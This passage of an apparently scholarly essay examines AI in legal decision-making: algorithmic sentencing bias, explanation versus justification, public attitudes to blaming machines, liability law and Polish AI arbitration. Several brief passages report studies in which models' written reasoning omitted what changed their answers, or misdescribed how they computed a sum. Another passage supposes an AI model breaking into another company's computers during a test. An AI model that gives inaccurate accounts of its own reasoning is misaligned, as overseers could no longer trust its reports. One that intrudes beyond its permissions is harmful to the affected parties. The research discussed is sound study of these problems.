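Oskar's case is the same as Leon's in every legally relevant respect, but the intuitive module proposes four years and nine months. Oskar lives in a district where most people belong to an ethnic minority, and judges in the past sentenced people from there more harshly. The law forbids the court to consider ethnic origin, but the module in effect uses Oskar's address as a proxy for it. The rational module finds the same justification as for Leon, so it does not veto the sentence. Oskar will spend nine extra months in prison because of where he lives, although every reason given in his judgment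 is true and lawful.

A better system could compare the two sentences, or run Oskar's case again with a different address. Either check might expose the problem even if nobody understood how the intuitive module works. But both test what influenced the decision, and the paper says it is "not important how the decision was reached".

### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Brożek and colleagues would probably reply that justifying a decision, which means showing that it is right in law, is different from explaining what caused it. They say explicitly that the rational module searches for a justification. A mathematician who guesses a theorem in a dream and proves it the next morning has still proved it. Brożek and colleagues could add that a prejudiced judge can also write a flawless judgment.

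This reply works well when the law allows only one answer. In Oskar's case, however, the stated reasons support any sentence from three to five years, so something else must have determined the exact length. Szot (2025), in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, argues similarly that when public authorities use AI, part of officials' discretion moves into the design and operation of the algorithm rather than disappearing. A court that cannot see the system's logic then cannot tell whether the authority acted arbitrarily, and the person appealing has to prove something they cannot prove. Szot proposes a minimum standard of "algorithmic justification" to shift that burden.

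Language models make the gap between reasons and causes easier to observe, because they can produce a decision and reasons for it in the same answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, tested for this gap by adding hints about the answer to questions and examining cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The results show that a model's written reasoning can omit what changed its answer, but the models are now old and the hints were artificial, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current system would do this in court.

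On the paper's view this need not matter, since the written reasoning might still be a good justification, but it would matter under the GDPR. The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons that led to it. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the result it reported on that basis did not match the assessment that lost her the contract. The Court required it to explain how it had reached that assessment. So a system that offered only an ex post justification would not satisfy the ruling, however good the justification was. The Court also suggested saying how different data would have changed the result. This is much closer to what Oskar needs, because it could reveal the effect of his address.

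### Knowing how a model learns and what it has learned

The paper's comparison with judges depends on the claim that "we at least know how [algorithms] work". Engineers do know how they train a model, but that doesn't mean they know what it has learned, and the paper admits that they may not know which pattern produced a decision. Oskar's lawyer needs to know which pattern it was. The judge and the algorithm may be equally opaque on that question, but that doesn't make the algorithm's opacity harmless.

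Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained models, shows how large the gap is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Although Anthropic had trained the model, it needed new research tools to discover how the model did the sum, and those tools gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

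This partly supports Brożek and colleagues. Researchers can record and alter a model's internal steps in a way nobody can with a judge's brain, so a model is easier to investigate. But that also gives courts a reason to insist that a model be investigated before they use it.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can follow directly. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that a simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. If Oskar's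 sentence came from such a list, his lawyer could see whether the list used his address.

Brożek and colleagues answer that algorithms shouldn't have to be more explainable than human decision-makers. This misses much of Rudin's argument, which doesn't depend on how transparent judges are. If an interpretable model is just as accurate, a court gains nothing by choosing a black box. They would have a better answer where the evidence is long case files, because a short list of rules may leave out too much of what matters in them.

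An interpretable model does not help, though, if its owner keeps it secret. In *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, Porębski (2024) distinguishes rules that people cannot interpret from rules that a company hides for business reasons. Porębski, who is at the same law faculty as some of the 2023 paper's authors, considers secrecy a particular threat when courts and other public bodies use machine learning. Secrecy is not among the four problems in the 2023 paper. Brożek and colleagues say there that "we" know how algorithms work, but this may be true of the developers without being true of the defendant.

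Szot's main example, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved secrecy as well as complexity. A risk-profiling system with secret criteria wrongly flagged thousands of families as possible fraudsters, and many were financially ruined. A simple scorecard would have left them just as helpless if the tax authorities had kept it secret. The Dutch government has since set up a public register that describes the purpose, data and general logic of the algorithms it uses.

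### Whether machines should meet a stricter standard

Philosophers had debated the comparison with human decision-makers before the 2023 paper. John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. People explain their decisions by giving reasons, without describing what happened in their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues thought similar explanations should usually be enough for machines. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that some situations call for a higher standard for algorithms.

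Brożek and colleagues agree with Zerilli's group, provided the algorithm performs no worse than a person. This condition is hard to check in sentencing, because there is no agreed list of correct sentences. An algorithm that matched past judges' decisions perfectly would also repeat their treatment of Oskar's neighbours.

Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, agrees that judges are a poor model. Simon argues that the main strand of American judicial reasoning breaks the norms of principled legal reasoning, for psychological reasons, and that an AI trained on judges' opinions could pick up the same faults. Developers could try to remove these faults, and the AI might then be more faithful to the law than the judges are. This supports what Brożek and colleagues say about judges, but it raises the question of why they want a system to "mimic" the human mind.

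There are two practical reasons to hold algorithms to a stricter standard than judges, even if both are equally biased. If every court in a country uses the same model, a single bias affects every defendant, whereas judges differ from one another and a court of appeal may not share the first judge's prejudice. A model is also much easier to test than a judge. A court could rerun Oskar's case with a hundred different addresses in a few minutes, but a judge who sentenced him again would remember the first decision.

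## What experiments, surveys and legal practice show about these claims

Brożek and his co-authors predict how people will react to machines, but neither their 2017 paper nor their 2023 paper reports an experiment. In 2017 they predicted that people who know they are dealing with a machine will not see it as the author of what it does, and that a law treating it as one would fail. In 2023 they predicted that people will be uneasy about an algorithm that decides legal cases because it has no mind, and much less because it is opaque. Other researchers have since tested parts of both predictions, mostly without setting out to.

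### Do people blame machines?

For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,315 US residents online. Each participant read about harm caused in medicine or war by an AI program, a robot or a human, acting either alone or under supervision. They rated how responsible the agent was, how much it deserved punishment and how aware it was of what it had done. A replication with another 244 participants, who were demographically representative, gave similar results.

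| Average rating (0 to 3) | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

Brożek and Jakubiec thought that people would blame Mr. Y, their android, no more than a falling stone, but participants rated machines' responsibility at around the middle of the scale. The results also cast doubt on Brożek and Jakubiec's premise that people understand responsibility through mental states, since participants wanted to punish machines that they considered barely aware of their actions. These results are averages, however, and a significant number of participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all.

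Other answers in the survey are more favourable to the 2017 paper. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55). Without assets a machine cannot pay damages, and without some independence it is hard to see how a criminal court could punish it. Participants also doubted that punishment would deter machines (−0.75) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They did think that machines could learn from their mistakes (0.55), but those who believed this most strongly were no keener on punishing machines. This makes it less likely that participants took "punish" to mean something like "correct".

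People seem able to blame a robot but don't want it to have a bank account, so a law that made robots pay for damage might be unpopular for a reason Brożek and Jakubiec did not give. People also held the individuals and companies involved with the robot responsible, which fits Waltermann's suggestion that the law could spread liability among several parties.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked more directly whether people ascribe a guilty mind to a machine. They gave 513 people in the US a story about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In half the versions, a dry season followed and many people fell ill. In the other half, heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

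Participants ascribed roughly as much knowledge and desire to the robot as to the employee and the company, and thought its action just as wrong. They also did not switch to more cautious wording for the robot, such as "had information" about the pollution. This seems to contradict the claim that people refuse to see something they know is a machine as an agent. But the story told half the participants that Jarvis knew, so agreeing that he knew may only show that they had read it. Participants also rated each wording separately, so someone who meant "knew" loosely could have agreed with all of them.

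People blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when it did no harm, and less than they blamed the employee or the company for the same illnesses. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody is hurt, people want to find a human who can answer for it. This is some of the best evidence for Brożek and Jakubiec, because courts usually deal with a machine only after it has hurt someone. Even so, blame for a robot that knew about the pollution was above the midpoint of the scale.

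Brożek and Jakubiec also said in 2017 that people can accept corporate liability without thinking that a company has a mind. But Stuart and Kneer's participants readily agreed that the company in the story "knew", and blamed it about as much as the employee. If people can talk about a company's knowledge this way, similar talk about a robot may not be much of an obstacle to a workable law.

In another experiment, with 347 participants, Kneer and Stuart varied the robot's abilities (*Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, 2021). They used three versions of Jarvis, all described as aware of a 20% chance of pollution. The simplest had no concept of pollution or human health. A more advanced version had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. The most advanced also had something like emotions, having learned, for example, to associate "distress" with a low battery.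 Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two, but adding emotions made no significant difference.

Brożek and Janik made emotion a condition of moral agency, but Kneer and Stuart's participants seem to have cared more about whether the robot understood people than whether it had emotions. But participants may not have believed that a robot "distressed" by a low battery felt anything, so the experiment is a weak test of what people would think of a machine with real emotions. Kneer and Stuart also concluded that people shift blame from a robot's owner to a more capable robot, but the effect on the owner's blame fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).

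In earlier experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Stuart and Kneer cite, roughly 60 to 70% of participants felt comfortable blaming artificial agents. Brożek and Jakubiec expected "most people" to do the opposite. Participants in all these studies only chose numbers or answers on a questionnaire, whereas a verdict follows evidence and argument and takes money or liberty from somebody. The experiments show that many people can think of a machine as blameworthy, but not that they would accept a court's decision to hold it liable instead of its maker.

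The robots were also imaginary, and the experiments predate ChatGPT. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people judge AI, lists the latest chatbots among subjects for future studies. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked about a real system in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds of their 300 US participants thought that ChatGPT might have at least some conscious experience, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. Thinking that a chatbot may be conscious is different from blaming it, but Mr. Y's friends stopped pitying him because they were sure he felt nothing, and many people are apparently less sure about a chatbot.

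### Human judges and algorithmic ones

Attitudes to automated judges are closer to what the 2023 paper would predict. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,822 participants and a pooled analysis of 3,039. Participants accepted that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases compared with technically complex ones.

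If opacity were the main worry, technical cases should have caused at least as much distrust, because they are harder for an outsider to follow. The greater distrust in emotional cases makes more sense if people think these cases need a judge with feelings. But this evidence is indirect, because an algorithm could also be worse at emotional cases, and participants may have been judging its competence.

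Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner tested the comparison between human and algorithmic black boxes in *The human black-box* (2022) and found that people think they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when they understand neither. Asking people to explain how a decision came about reduced their confidence more when the decision-maker was human. The researchers suggest that people project their own way of thinking onto other humans more than onto algorithms. This fits what Brożek and colleagues say about judges. The finding explains why people worry less about judges, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to worry about algorithms. People could also conclude from it that they should check judges more carefully.

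A Japanese study seems to go the other way. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) asked people to imagine being jurors in a murder trial. A judge and an AI always disagreed, one recommending prison and the other a suspended sentence. In the first experiment a woman had killed her husband, and in the second a man had killed his mother. Some participants read about mitigating circumstances, such as the husband's violence or the mother's terminal cancer and wish to die. Watamura and colleagues expected these participants to side with the judge, but it made no difference in either experiment who had recommended which sentence.

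On a scale where 1 meant a suspended sentence and 8 meant prison, the mitigating circumstances lowered the average from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. This large effect suggests that participants may have ignored both recommendations and decided on the facts, which would produce the same figures as trusting the judge and the AI equally. Attention checks excluded many participants, leaving 787 of 1,735 in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second.

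Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is harder to reconcile with the 2023 paper. Participants trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot showed empathy towards the defendant. Brożek and colleagues expected the strangeness to last as long as people know that a "soulless" algorithm is deciding. If a show of empathy is enough to remove it, designers could remove it without giving the machine a mind or improving its decisions.

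### Are machine decisions really less predictable?

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions in cases where following the law conflicted with doing justice. The human participants balanced the two, while the models mostly followed whichever one they were told to and ignored the other. The models' decisions also varied far less than the humans' did.

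In Katz and Zamir's study, the machines were the more predictable decision-makers, whereas the unpredictability problem assumes that a machine's answers may surprise people. Their rigidity might still surprise a litigant, for example if a model enforced a deadline that nearly any judge would have relaxed. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide. The study used general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, and a system trained on past judgments to find hidden patterns, like the one Brożek and colleagues imagine, could behave differently.

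They also found that asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, "in contrast to humans". So both did affect people's decisions, which raises a problem for the paper's view that argument does little to shape a judge's decision. The result is also a reason for caution about using a language model in the proposed two-part system, because having to give reasons may do less to correct a model than a person.

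### Who pays under the law

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay opposing AI personhood, recounts that hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. Later EU proposals dropped it, and Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, notes that it has not resurfaced in the Parliament's resolutions.

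This is weak evidence for Brożek and Jakubiec's view, because the idea never became law and nobody found out whether courts would have applied it. The experts who opposed it understood it well enough to object on technical, ethical and legal grounds. Their opposition is closer to the view of Bryson and colleagues, who think machine personhood is possible but harmful, than to the view that it cannot fit people's concepts.

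EU law has since concentrated on claims against people and companies. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused the harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Anyone injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. European lawmakers thus provided for compensation without creating electronic persons, and treated opacity as a practical problem of proof.

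Several US states have banned AI personhood. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these laws, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that rule out legal personhood for AI, declare that it is not conscious, or contain related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a bill by 94 votes to 2, and that the bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". The sponsor of Ohio's bill gave the religious reason that human beings bear God's image.

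The Ohio sponsor's reason is a form of restrictivism. The Oklahoma sponsor's worry suggests a different view, since a legislator who thought that nobody could accept an AI as responsible for an accident would have little reason to forbid it. The bans are also weaker evidence of public opinion than their number suggests, because many of the bills share nearly identical text and some cover AI only as one item in a long list. Washington's bill, for example, followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights, and would also deny legal status to the weather.

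Even without such a ban, the authorities' choice of whom to pursue after an accident would be weak evidence of whom people blame. Suppose an AI model broke into another company's computers during a test. Its developer might well call the model reckless, but an agency that wanted to punish someone would have to pursue the developer or another company or person, because there is no legal way to pursue the model. Brożek and Jakubiec would expect the agency to do this, but it would have to do so even if people blamed the model.

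### AI in Polish arbitration

No court seems to use the two-part system from the 2023 paper, but Ultima Ratio, an online arbitration court in Warsaw, uses AI for a similar purpose. Arbitration is a private alternative to the state courts that the parties must agree to use. The Association of Notaries of the Republic of Poland runs the court, now called the Electronic Centre for Arbitration and Mediation. Polishscience.pl's *Ultima Ratio* (2020) describes a plan for AI to draft complete judgments, including the reasons, and take over up to 80% of the work on a case. According to AlgorithmWatch's *All Rise For the Honorable AI*, that system never became operational, and Ultima Ratio turned to language models from Microsoft and OpenAI instead.

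Its founder, Robert Szczepanek, now says the drafting of judgments is fully automated. In XYZ's *Justice at speed*, he says drafting used to take an arbitrator three to four hours and now takes a few minutes. The AI also prepares a timeline of events and a map of the points in dispute. A human arbitrator still decides who is right and is legally responsible for the ruling. These are the founder's own claims about the product, and they don't include how often arbitrators change a draft.

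This division of labour is a partly human version of what Brożek and colleagues proposed. The arbitrator supplies the decision, and the machine finds the reasons. In their design, however, the search for reasons can fail, which sends the decision back. A language model can write fluent reasons for a bad decision, so the arbitrator has to notice when the drafted reasons are unsound. Marcin Górski, a Polish lawyer and law professor, has a more basic objection, reported by AlgorithmWatch. He thinks the reasons for a decision should be the judge's own reasoning, not an algorithm's interpretation of it. According to the 2023 paper, however, even the reasons judges write themselves are mostly an interpretation of their reasoning.

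At another Polish arbitration court, ENOIK, the roles are reversed, with the algorithm suggesting who should win and the arbitrator making the decision. Bałos, Jasińska and Więzowska-Czepiel (2025) explain in *Polski wkład w rozwój narzędzi AI wspierających arbitrów w procesie orzekania* that the developers trained the algorithm on more than 500,000 court judgments. The developers then investigated its mistakes using Shapley values, which estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. One cause was that the model gave weight to whether the claimant had sent a demand for payment, which has no bearing on who should win. Someone looking for a good justification afterwards could easily have missed this in cases where the result was legally defensible. The developers found it by examining how the model had reached its answer, a question Brożek and colleagues consider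 unimportant. Arbitrators also see which factors influenced each prediction.

State courts are more cautious. Bałos and colleagues report that Polish courts did not use AI even as an assistant in 2025, and that Estonia's justice ministry has denied widespread reports that it was building a robot judge. In Germany, a computer can issue a payment order without human involvement, but this is only a formal demand for money and does not have the force of a judgment.

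The Polish arbitration courts show that some businesses will accept AI in handling their disputes. But those businesses agreed to arbitration, their disputes are mostly about unpaid money, and a person signs the ruling. A defendant facing prison has not agreed to the process and may feel differently about reasons written by a machine.
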